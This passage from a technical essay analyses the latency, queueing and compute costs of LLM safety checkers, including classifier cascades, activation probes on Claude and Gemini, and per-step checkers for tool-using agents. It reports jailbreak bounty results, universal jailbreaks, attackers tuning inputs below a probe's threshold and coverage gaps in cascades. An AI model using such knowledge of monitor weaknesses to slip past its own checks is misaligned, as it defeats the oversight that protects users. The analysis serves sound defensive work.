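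Larger pools also need proportionally less spare capacity, because the number of spare servers needed to keep the same chance of waiting grows roughly with the square root of the workload. If traffic grew tenfold again, to 120 answers a second, about 73 shared servers would give roughly the same chance of waiting as eight do at 12 answers a second.

Pooling works best when any server can take any check. A cache for each answer ties that answer's chunks to one machine, which partly recreates the separate queues. Uber's checker has less of this problem because it mostly caches shared instructions and policy. Its router sends each check to a healthy worker in the same region, taking into account what each worker has cached. Keeping checks within a region limits the damage from a regional failure, but each region then needs its own spare capacity.

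A shared queue can also make short texts wait longer. Take the earlier mixture of 20-millisecond and 180-millisecond checks on two servers, both 80% busy. If one server takes only the short checks and the other only the long ones, the short checks wait an average of 40 milliseconds and the long ones 360. If the servers share a queue, both kinds wait about 90 milliseconds on average. Separate queues give a lower average wait over all checks, 72 milliseconds, because most checks are short. At light load, the shared queue gives the lower overall average.

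### Batching under load

The SentGuard example does not yet include batching. *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length* (2024) describes dynamic batching, in which a server that becomes free takes everything in the queue as one batch. Batch size therefore grows automatically with the load.

Suppose, to invent a split of SentGuard's 36 milliseconds, that a batch takes 30 milliseconds to run plus 6 for each text in it. The checks that arrive during one batch make up the next, so if checks arrive at a rate λ per millisecond, a batch takes about

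T = 30 + 6λT, or T = 30/(1 − 6λ)

On average, a new check waits for half of the batch in progress and then goes through its own, which takes about 1.5 × T in total, where T is the time to process one batch. This is about 90 milliseconds at 5 answers a second, 190 milliseconds at 8, and 1.1 seconds at 10. The true averages are somewhat higher because batches are uneven. Batching raises the server's limit sixfold, to 10.4 answers a second, but latency still rises steeply near that limit.

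At 1.6 answers a second, this batching server would take just under 60 milliseconds from arrival to verdict, compared with 248 milliseconds for a server without batching and with constant check times. *Queueing Analysis of GPU-Based Inference Servers with Dynamic Batching* (2019) studies the same model, in which batch time grows linearly with batch size. Its simple upper bound on average latency came close to the exact value and to the latency of real GPU servers.

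Batching also improved throughput in a test of a real checker. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, tested a small classifier with 147 million parameters that reads a text in one pass and generates no text. On one A100, it took 20 milliseconds per text and completed 51 texts a second when handling them one at a time. Under heavy load, with batches of up to 64, throughput rose almost fourfold to 193.6 texts a second, but median latency rose 24-fold to 480 milliseconds, and 99th-percentile latency was 900 milliseconds.

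The server handled 193.6 texts a second with a latency of roughly half a second each, so by Little's law about 90 texts were in the system at once, more than one full batch. A full batch takes about 330 milliseconds at that rate, so much of the latency came from waiting for an earlier batch to finish. The test probably ran the server close to its limit, and users would see much shorter delays at half the load.

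Batching settings and the software that runs the model also affect speed. Minko and colleagues let the server wait up to 50 milliseconds for a batch to fill. On a quiet server, that wait could lengthen a 20-millisecond check to 70 milliseconds. The same model on the same GPU completed only 148.2 texts a second in PyTorch, a common framework for running models, with a 99th-percentile latency of 1,700 milliseconds. The faster results came from TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for optimising models. An older model of the same family, also running in PyTorch, failed or timed out on 13% of requests.

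### Running the checker on the generator's hardware

The checker can run on its own GPU or share the generator's. In *HE-Guardrail*'s tests, which ran models on encrypted text, a checker on a second GPU added no delay, while putting the checker and generator in one batch cut the number of concurrent requests from sixteen to eight.

The cut in capacity follows from how the encryption packs data. One batch has 32,768 slots and each text takes up 2,048, so sixteen texts fit. A guarded request needs two copies of its text, one for the generator and one for the checker, so only eight requests fit. If a batch takes the same time either way, a server that was 46% busy without the checker becomes 92% busy with it. In the single-server formula, that raises the wait from 0.85 times the service time to 11.8 times. A checker that adds no latency on an idle server can therefore still cause long waits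 at the busiest hour. Batch servers follow the formula only loosely, but their waits also rise as they get busier.

The result for the second GPU applies only to checkers that can run while the generator writes. All three checkers tested could do so, because they read either the user's prompt or the generator's internal signals. Checks on chunks of the output can also run during generation, except for the check on the last chunk.

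The three checkers also differ in how much memory they use and how many attacks they stop. Llama Guard needed about 140 GiB of extra memory on the second GPU and reduced the average attack success rate from 11.0% to 7.1%. GradSafe, which examines how the generator's parameters would change in response to a prompt, needed about 110 GiB and reduced the success rate to 10.8%. JBShield, which reads one set of internal values, needed only about 5 GiB, but attacks succeeded as often as without it.

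Running models on encrypted text takes an unusual amount of computation, so the halving is not a general rule. On ordinary text, a small checker running on the generator's GPU should use much less of the GPU's capacity, as PGuard's throughput loss of about 2% suggests.

### The extra load from regenerated answers

Some systems ask the generator to try again when the checker blocks an answer. If the checker blocks a share p of all attempts, and each new attempt has the same chance of failing, the average number of attempts per answer is

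1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

Both the generators and the checker carry this extra load. At p = 5% it adds 5.3%, and the effect on waiting times depends on how busy the checker already is. If the server in the example runs all 16 checks on every attempt at 1.6 answers a second, its utilization rises from 0.92 to 0.97, and the average wait with variable check times rises from 0.42 seconds to about 1.2. At p = 7.8% the server has no spare capacity and the queue grows without limit. In general, regeneration overloads a checker once p reaches 1 − ρ, where ρ is the utilization before any retries.

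Chunk checks reduce the extra load because they stop a bad attempt early. If a blocked attempt uses only a fraction f of the checks that a full answer needs, the load factor becomes

1 + f × p/(1 − p)

If f is 27%, SentGuard's highest average across its five test sets, and p is 5%, the extra load is 1.4% and the average wait rises from 423 to about 515 milliseconds. False alarms can come anywhere in an answer, so they may use more checks than this estimate assumes.

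The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being blocked, but in practice some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a blocked answer. Suppose 5% of prompts fail every time, all others pass at once, and the system allows five retries, as the CARE method does. Each failing prompt then uses six attempts, so the load factor is 0.95 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.25, compared with 1.05 from 1/(1 − p) with p at 5%. If the checker reads every attempt in full, the server in the example overloads at 1.6 answers a second, and at 1.2 the average wait rises from 81 to 229 milliseconds. A limit of one or two retries removes most of this extra load, and few answers are lost if the prompts that fail twice would mostly have kept failing.

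### Published load tests and how to read them

Developers have published few tests of checkers under load. Kavumba and colleagues, for example, report that StreamGuard makes 105 to 420 decisions a second, depending on its size, but they timed each version alone. If requests arrived at that rate, the server would always be busy and its queue would grow without limit. At 70% utilization, the largest version could make about 74 decisions a second without batching. That is too few to check every token of two answers that each arrive at 40 tokens a second.

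Uber's test varied the load from 5 to 50 checks a second. The accelerator was less than 65% busy throughout, so the test stopped before the point where waiting times rise steeply. If busy time grows in proportion to traffic, the accelerator would reach its limit somewhere above 77 checks a second, but the published figures stop at 50. The 99th percentile latency was already 77 milliseconds at 5 checks a second, four times the median. With so little traffic, few checks could have been waiting for others, so most of that gap probably came from differences between prompts.

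*BACGUARD* (2026) tests a different kind of checker, which decides whether a user of a web application may see the data that a request asks for. It handles most requests quickly and sends the difficult ones to a language model. In a test with 300 concurrent requests, a tenth of which went to the language model, throughput fell from 232 requests a second without the checker to 42 with it. The median request still took only 27.7 milliseconds, but those sent to the language model took about 2 seconds. The 95th and 99th percentiles were also close to 2 seconds, because when a tenth of requests are slow, any percentile above the 90th mostly measures the slow ones. At 42 requests a second, the language model handled only about four a second, so by Little's law about eight were in progress at a time.

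How the test sends its requests also affects the result. *LLMRunner* (2026), a tool for testing model servers, offers two modes. In an open-loop test, requests arrive at a fixed average rate however slowly the server responds, so the queue grows as the server nears its limit. In a closed-loop test, a fixed number of simulated users each wait for a reply, pause, and send the next request, so they slow down whenever the server does. Their arrival rate is

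number of users ÷ (response time + pause)

Closed-loop tests can make an overloaded server look stable. Ten simulated users who each send a new check as soon as the last one finishes would keep the SentGuard server fully busy, at 27.8 checks a second, and each would see a steady response time of 360 milliseconds. Twenty users would see 720 milliseconds at the same throughput. In an open-loop test with checks arriving at 28 a second, the queue would keep growing.

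The right kind of load test depends on whether the generator waits for each check. If it does, an answer cannot send its next check until the last one returns, so each answer behaves like a simulated user in a closed-loop test. If the generator keeps writing, checks arrive whether or not the checker keeps up, so an open-loop test is more realistic. In either case, users keep starting new answers, so a test with a fixed number of answers in progress will understate the wait.

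The test must also run long enough for the queue to settle. At 1.6 answers a second in the example, random swings in the queue take about 20 seconds to fade, so a half-minute run that starts with an empty queue would underestimate the wait. Running the test for several minutes at each of a few traffic levels, with chunks arriving at the generator's real pace, would show the level at which waits start to rise sharply.

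## Using a strong checker on only part of the traffic

A company can also shorten the queue for a strong checker by sending it fewer texts. In a cascade, a checker that uses little compute reads everything the generators write and sends suspicious texts to the strong checker, which decides whether to block them. Everything else goes straight to the user.

### What a cascade saves and what it misses

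If the cheap checker costs c₁ per text, the strong one costs c₂, and the cheap checker escalates a share f of the traffic, the average cost per text is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

The costs can be in GPU time, money or arithmetic operations, as long as both use the same unit. Suppose the strong checker takes 36 milliseconds, as SentGuard does, and a hypothetical faster checker takes 12 and passes a tenth of the texts on to the strong one. The average check then takes 15.6 milliseconds, or 43% of the strong checker's time. With both checkers on one server and 1.6 answers a second arriving, the server would be 40% busy instead of 92%. By the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, the average wait would be about 8 milliseconds, compared with 212 for the strong checker alone. The texts that go through both checkers take 48 milliseconds to check instead of 36.

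A cascade uses more compute than the strong checker alone when the fraction of outputs escalated, f, exceeds 1 − c₁/c₂, which is two thirds in this example. Ordinary traffic is unlikely to exceed this threshold, but traffic to a chemistry laboratory's assistant might if the checker looks for chemical weapons.

The cascade can't catch harmful texts that the first checker misses, because they never reach the strong checker. If the first checker escalates 90% of harmful texts and the strong one blocks 95% of those, the cascade blocks 85.5%. Even a perfect strong checker would only raise that to 90%. Lowering the first checker's threshold makes it miss fewer harmful texts, but it also escalates more harmless ones, which raises f, the fraction of texts escalated.

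The system blocks a harmless text only if both checkers flag it. If the first checker flags 9% of harmless texts and the strong one flags 1%, and their errors are independent, the cascade blocks 0.09%. The real figure will usually be higher, because the two checkers often wrongly flag the same texts, but it cannot exceed 1%. A flag from the first checker only sends the text to the strong one, so a builder can set the first checker to flag texts far more readily than a checker that works alone.

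### Constitutional Classifiers and the 23.7% overhead

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described two generations of a checker for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of allowed and forbidden topics, called a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They then trained one classifier to read the user's message and another to read the answer token by token and stop it if necessary.

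Anthropic's prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly all questions in a domain. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One report seemed to succeed, but a software error had let up to 128 tokens reach the user after the classifier flagged the answer.

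The prototype was too strict to deploy because it refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai chat service. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a cheaper and more lenient version from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and tested it on the topic of chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the generator.

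Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. The rise was 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. The post also describes a public challenge in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

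The 23.7% figure is estimated from prices, not measured from running time. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. They counted the tokens each model would process and applied Anthropic's public prices. At early 2025 prices, the generator costs about 6.7 cents for an average exchange and the two classifiers together add 1.6 cents, or 23.8%, which is close to the published figure.

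About 97% of the tokens the classifiers read in this calculation are input, because people send long documents and the model rereads the whole conversation at each turn. The compute this kind of checker needs therefore depends mostly on how efficiently it reads long inputs. The calculation assumes that the output classifier reads each answer once, after it is complete, although Sharma and colleagues designed it to work token by token.

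### Four systems compared

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared its own implementation of the two-classifier design with three newer systems. The first replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question, because some harmful answers look innocent without the question. It needed 50% more compute because it used a larger model to read the answers. The second system reduced the compute with a cascade of two exchange classifiers, and the third did so with a cascade that starts with a probe.

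People who tried to break the systems could again earn rewards. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it alone got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Model guarded | Compute (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
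|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cascade of two classifiers fits the cost formula well. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the strong one and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the strong classifier on everything. The first classifier accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77%, matching the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

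The earlier exchange classifier cost 5.4 times as much as the cascade, but cascading explains only part of the difference. If the cascade's cost of 27.8 is 0.43 of the strong classifier's, the strong classifier alone would cost about 64 on the table's scale, compared with 150 for the exchange classifier. A newer model and better serving software therefore cut the cost by a factor of about 2.3, and cascading cut it by another factor of 2.3. Cunningham and colleagues credit the newer strong classifier with a threefold saving. If that were exact, the cascade would have cost about 22, so some of their figures must be rounded or leave out some of the cost.

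The lightweight classifier used 77% of the cascade's compute, so escalating fewer texts could not have saved much more. Even with no escalation, the cascade would still have used 21 units of compute on this scale. The next large saving had to come from a way to read all the traffic with less compute.

### How a probe reuses the generator's work

A linear probe uses activations that the generator has already computed, so it doesn't need to process the conversation itself. It multiplies each of a token's activations by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

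Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference in computation with a generator with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all the layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A small external classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe that needs so few operations can still add delay. ADTGuard's much larger probe slowed answers by 12% because the generator waited for it. Khatri and colleagues ran a probe of 12.6 million parameters alongside the generator and report that it took under a millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. They give the total latency as the longer of the two times instead of their sum, which is right only if the generator never waits for the probe's verdict.

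Like Kelp, Anthropic's probe learns from one label per exchange but has to score every token. If it were trained to match the label on every token, it would learn to flag harmless openings that sometimes lead to harmful answers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The training penalty is then heavy when the probe confidently scores even one token of a harmless exchange as harmful, but almost zero when it gives a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer.

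The researchers also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number per answer. Attacks succeeded more often when the researchers left out the averaging or the weighting, or when the probe read only some of the layers.

The researchers compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems. They set each checker to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chats. The probe let about 1.4% of the attacks through. It did better than the smaller external classifier and almost as well as the larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so its mistaken refusals affect scientists and students more than the average refusal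 rate suggests.

### Combining the probe with an external classifier

The probe and the external classifier made less similar errors than two external classifiers did. An attack that got past one was therefore less likely to get past the other, and combining the two let fewer attacks through than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the combination's weights on the same attacks they used to measure it, which usually overstates performance. The effect is probably small here, since equal weights worked almost as well.

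In the final system, the probe watches every exchange while Claude writes. When its score passes a threshold, an external classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a system gives verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the external classifier, and the final score would have led to refusals on 0.05% of all traffic.

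When the probe uses almost no compute, the formula reduces to f × c₂. If the strong classifier uses 64 units of compute on the table's scale, 5.5% of that is 3.5, which matches the published figure. The published 40-fold saving over the first exchange classifier therefore combines an 18-fold saving from escalating only 5.5% of traffic with a 2.3-fold saving from a strong classifier that uses less compute. In offline tests, the same kind of cascade used 100 times less compute than running the strong classifier on everything, which would mean escalating about 1% of traffic. Real traffic evidently triggered the probe more often.

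The probe also limits what the cascade can catch, because the external classifier never sees an attack that the probe scores below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many attacks fall below the threshold that gives 5.5%. Their results for the probe alone are encouraging, but they come from fixed attacks that people had aimed at other systems. An attacker who faces the probe can try variations until one scores below the threshold.

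### How strong the robustness evidence is

By these figures, the system that uses the least compute is also the hardest to break. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found an attack that got all eight questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

One vulnerability is too few to estimate the rate precisely, though. If the final system were as easy to break as the one with separate classifiers, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as easy to break as the two-classifier cascade, they would have found one or none almost half the time. The test therefore gives little reason to believe that the probe made the system more robust than the earlier cascade.

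There is better evidence that reading the question and answer together helps. The three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, while the system with separate classifiers had 13 in 695,000. If all four were equally robust, a gap at least that large in favour of the newer ones would occur by chance 4–5% of the time. That calculation treats queries as independent, but one skilled tester can find several related vulnerabilities, so the true uncertainty is larger.

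The tests also changed between systems. For the two cascades, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the marking scheme. These changes probably made the later tests harder, so a direct comparison would understate the cascades' robustness. However, expert testers outside the reward programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers. The paper reports no result from a similar attempt on the probe system, so its clean record may partly reflect who tested it.

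The systems also guarded three different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little, because earlier work showed that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Figures from Sharma and colleagues support this argument. On a sample of attack prompts, the model's own safety training reduced the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while the two classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. But the argument is weaker for the probe system. The probe reads the guarded model's activations, which would differ in another model, so the guarded model is in effect part of the checker.

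Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe system refused 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic's post about the new system, calls this an 87% drop. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Refusals have clearly become rare, but the probe system refused slightly more traffic than the cascade of two classifiers it replaced, which refused 0.036%.

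### Computation saved, delay unmeasured

According to the post, the probe system adds roughly 1% to compute "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". Anthropic ran the system on Sonnet 4.5, whose list price is one-fifth that of Opus 4. The external classifier uses the same amount of compute whichever model it guards, so it adds a larger percentage when the model itself uses less. If compute is proportional to list price, 1% on Opus 4 would be about 5% on Sonnet 4.5.

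Another rough estimate starts from the 23.7% overhead that Sharma and colleagues calculated for their classifiers. If the newer paper's reference system had the same overhead, 3.5% of it would be about 0.8%. The two estimates differ by a factor of six, and neither is a measurement, but either would still be a small fraction of the original overhead.

These figures do not measure how long users wait, because Cunningham and colleagues report computation and a shadow deployment cannot delay users. The added delay is probably very small for the 94.5% of traffic that the probe does not escalate. For the remaining 5.5%, the system must either pause the answer while the external classifier checks the exchange or keep displaying it before the classifier reaches a verdict.

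That pause could be noticeable in long conversations. If the probe triggers the classifier halfway through an answer, the classifier has no cache for that conversation and must read all of it. At the invented reading speed of 0.02 milliseconds per token from the earlier example, it would need about 0.4 seconds to read the 2025 sample's average input of 19,323 tokens. Averaged over all traffic, this adds only about 21 milliseconds, but more than 5% of requests would be slow, so the 95th percentile of the added delay would be the full 0.4 seconds.

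The delays would also fall repeatedly on the same people. Someone who studies toxicology is much more likely to set off the probe than someone who asks for a recipe, and may do so with every message. A team that runs such a cascade should therefore report latency for escalated requests separately from the rest.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also used probes in production, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash or the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted to classify the request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This comparison is less demanding than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's external classifiers were trained specifically for the task.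 The Google probes also read only the user's input, so they check requests before the generator answers but don't check the answers.

Their cascade has two thresholds. The system treats requests with low probe scores as harmless and those with high scores as harmful, and sends only the ones in between to a language model. In the cost formula, f is the share of traffic between the thresholds. The strong checker doesn't have to review obvious attacks, but a harmless request with a very high score gets no second opinion, whereas in Anthropic's design every high-scoring request gets one.

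A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. By the formula, that corresponds to sending Flash about 2% of requests. Sending it 8% reduced the error further. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide, so the exact order of the best systems is uncertain.

Their main difficulty was long inputs. Some probes average their scores over the whole text. If a 20,000-token prompt contains a harmful passage of 100 tokens, that passage makes up only 0.5% of the average and can have almost no effect on it. The researchers instead tried taking the highest score in the text, or the highest average over any ten tokens in a row. They found that training on long texts gave similar results but took more than ten times as much computation.

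This problem is also relevant to Anthropic's results. Cunningham and colleagues capped the exchanges in their offline probe tests at 20,000 tokens, but the average input in the 2025 sample of Claude.ai traffic was 19,323 tokens, so some real conversations must be longer than any in those tests. However, their probe uses a running average of recent scores, which should dilute a short harmful passage much less than an average over the whole text would.

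The two companies also differ on how well probes resist determined attackers. Anthropic's post argues that attackers can craft inputs that trick a model's final output, but will find it much harder to manipulate its internal activations. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. The evidence favours the more cautious view of probes used alone. The 1,736 hours of testing that Anthropic describes were against a probe combined with an external classifier, so they don't show how well the probe would work without it.

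### OpenAI's topic filters and reasoning checker

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a cascade that selects texts by subject. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers identify the relevant texts. Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict, then reviews those texts.

A topic filter can probably miss less harm than a lightweight checker that looks for harm directly, because a subject is easier to recognise than an attempt to evade safeguards. But the filter must also escalate every harmless question on the subject. If 4% of traffic concerned biology, f could not fall below 4% unless the filter missed some of that traffic. The classifiers are meant to have high recall, but OpenAI does not report what share they catch, so the maximum share of harm this cascade could catch is unknown.

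In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute, which is an overhead of 19% on the other 84%. The 16% is the highest share OpenAI reports, not a typical one. OpenAI says it often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. The overhead is far above Anthropic's 1%, but the two figures cover different work. OpenAI's checker writes out its reasoning, which multiplies the compute each check needs, and it reviews images and video while the generator is producing them.

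Even with that much compute, the strong checker makes mistakes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested checkers on texts that each came with several policies, and counted an answer as correct only if the checker applied every policy correctly. Safety Reasoner was correct on 52.2% of texts, and the two open models that OpenAI released for the same job were correct on 46.3% and 43.6%. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than its open models, so the strong checker at the end of a cascade need not be a reasoning model.

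According to the same report, the open models are slow and costly to run on all of a platform's content. Besides filtering by topic, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user receives the answer before the verdict. A low compute bill and fast responses therefore don't prove that a cascade has made strong checking cheap, because users may have seen unchecked text.

### One probe for each generator

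A probe's weights are fitted to one generator's activations, and even another model of the same size will use its activations differently. Khatri and colleagues trained their probe on a single model and say they have not tested whether it transfers to others. Anthropic used activations from Sonnet 4 in its experiments and from Sonnet 4.5 in the final system.

A company with five generators would need five probes, each with its own threshold, and would have to revisit a probe whenever its generator changed, which weakens the case for a shared checker. In Anthropic's design, the same external classifier could serve all five generators, but the system's refusal threshold would have to be set again for each, because the final score includes the probe's score.

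Retraining a probe should take fairly little compute and little new data. A linear probe on 46 layers of 4,096 activations has fewer than 190,000 weights, compared with billions in an external classifier. The labelled examples can be reused, and Cunningham and colleagues found that about a quarter of their training data was enough. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained from different random starting points vary considerably in quality, so they train many and keep the best, which is practical only because each probe is small.

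Testing is the larger expense. The evidence for Anthropic's final system comes from 1,736 hours of attacks on one generator, which does not show how well a new probe would work on another generator. A company could rerun stored attacks against each new probe at little cost, but this would not test the probe against attacks designed specifically for it.

The probe also has to run inside the generator's server, so the team that operates the generator must install and maintain it. For rented models, a company still needs an external classifier as its cheap checker. Suppose half of a company's traffic comes from its own models, where a probe escalates 5.5% of outputs to the strong checker. The other half comes from rented models, where a cheap classifier costs a third as much as the strong checker and escalates 10%. Checking would cost about 24% as much as running the strong checker on everything,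 and the rented half would account for almost nine tenths of that cost.

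## Several models or agents that share one checker

Many systems split a task among several models or agents, which pass work to one another and call tools such as web search or email. If the system checks every step, one task can need dozens of checks. The delay they add depends mostly on how many run one after another.

### Delay along a chain

Each step in a chain needs the output of the previous step. If every step waits for an approved input, n checks that take D each add n × D to the task. Checking an answer in chunks can let most of the checking happen while the generator is still writing, but only within that answer. Each handover still adds at least one full check.

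In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the delay from checking each tool call on AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools. Their checker, also called StepGuard, is a four-billion-parameter model. Before each tool call runs, it reads the user's request, the list of tools, the task history and the proposed call, then writes a verdict. A check took 599.9 milliseconds and the agent made 4.22 calls per task on average, so checking took 2.53 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the total task time.

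With the checker, the success rate of attacks fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks. On AgentDyn, another set of tasks, the attack success rate fell only from 21.2% to 9.3%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 73.3% to 66.7%.

A checker can also change how many steps the agent takes. With ShieldAgent-THU, each check took 896.3 milliseconds and the agent made 5.86 calls per task. Checking took 5.25 seconds, or 12.04% of the task, so the whole task took about 44 seconds, compared with 35 with StepGuard. The longer checks account for less than a third of that gap. Much of the rest probably comes from false alarms, because the agent has to try something else when the checker blocks a harmless call. In a separate test, ShieldAgent-THU allowed only 42% of safe actions.

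The 7% figure applies to one agent and one checker. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports 1.57 seconds per check for a checker that also reviews every tool call, while the agent, GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step. Checking added 42% to the running time, so a one-minute task would take about 85 seconds. The overhead was higher than 7% because each check took 2.6 times as long as StepGuard's and the agent's steps were about half as long as those in the AgentDojo tests.

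Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds per step on the same hardware, but it returned only "safe" or "unsafe". Safety Sentry also wrote a reason and, when it referred a step to a person, a question for them to answer. Writing the reason adds 1.42 seconds to every step but saves the person some reading when a case reaches them. If it saved 30 seconds per case (an invented figure), it would shorten the average task when more than about 5% of steps went to a person.

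### Delay across parallel branches

Suppose a system sends ten agents to research different parts of a question and then combines their findings. The checks can run at the same time, so ten checks may take no longer than one. But the combining step needs all ten findings, so it can't start until the last one has been checked.

If slow checks occur independently, the chance that at least one of n checks exceeds the 99th percentile is

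1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 9.6% for 10 branches and 63% for 100. With 100 branches and Uber's checker at its busiest tested load, most tasks would include a check that took longer than 104 milliseconds. To keep the chance of a slow check at 1% per task, a team with 100 branches would have to set its target at the 99.99th percentile. Measuring that well takes about a million runs, if the team wants 100 of them above the line.

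These figures give the chance that at least one check is slow, which can be higher than the chance that the task is late. If ten agents finish 200 milliseconds apart, a check that takes 80 milliseconds longer than usual delays the task only if it is the check on the last agent's output. The chance of that is 1%. The chance of a delay rises to 9.6% if all the agents finish together, as they might if each writes an answer of the same length.

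Branches that finish together cause a second problem because they send their checks in a burst. If 100 checks of 36 milliseconds each arrive at once at a server that handles them one at a time, the last verdict comes after 3.6 seconds. Ten such servers sharing the checks would take 0.36 seconds. A server that takes 30 milliseconds per batch plus 6 per text, as in the earlier batching example, would take 0.63 seconds to check all 100 in one batch. Such a burst can therefore add far more delay than a rare slow check.

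Some systems send a second copy of a check to another server if the first server has not responded in time. If they wait until the 95th-percentile response time before sending it, the extra load is at most about 5%. The copy helps when the first server is busy or faulty, but not when the text is long, which was probably the main reason for Uber's slow checks at light load.

### Which steps to check

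An invented research task shows how much the choice of steps matters. A planner writes a plan, and ten researchers each run four web searches and write notes. A writer turns the notes into a report for the user and then emails it to a client. That makes 53 outputs and tool calls. If every check takes 0.6 seconds, as StepGuard's does, and the checker can handle ten texts at once without slowing down, the options compare as follows:

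| What the system checks | Checks per task | Checks in sequence | Added delay | Checker time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every output and tool call | 53 | 8 | 4.8 s | 31.8 s |
| Searches, report and email | 42 | 6 | 3.6 s | 25.2 s |
| Plan, report and email | 3 | 3 | 1.8 s | 1.8 s |
| Report and email | 2 | 2 | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Report only | 1 | 1 | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |

The delay grows eightfold from the bottom row to the top, but the checker's work grows 53-fold. By the bottleneck rule, a server that runs one check at a time could support fewer than two tasks a minute if it checked everything, and 50 a minute if it checked only the report and the email.

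Checking only the report uses the least checker time but leaves the largest gap, because the email and anything else an agent does along the way go unchecked. If the report fails its check, all the work that went into it is also wasted.

Checking only steps with outside effects closes much of that gap, because an internal message does no harm until somebody or something acts on it. But it is hard to decide what counts as an outside effect. Even a seemingly harmless web search sends its text to another company's server, and a query could contain a client's name or a password. Counting searches as outside effects raises the number of checks from 2 to 42.

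The checker may also miss harm in the last step. Suppose one agent copies salaries from a confidential file, another turns them into a table, and a third emails the table to a client. The email looks ordinary if the checker has no record of where the numbers came from. StepGuard therefore reads the task's history, which gives it more text to read at each step.

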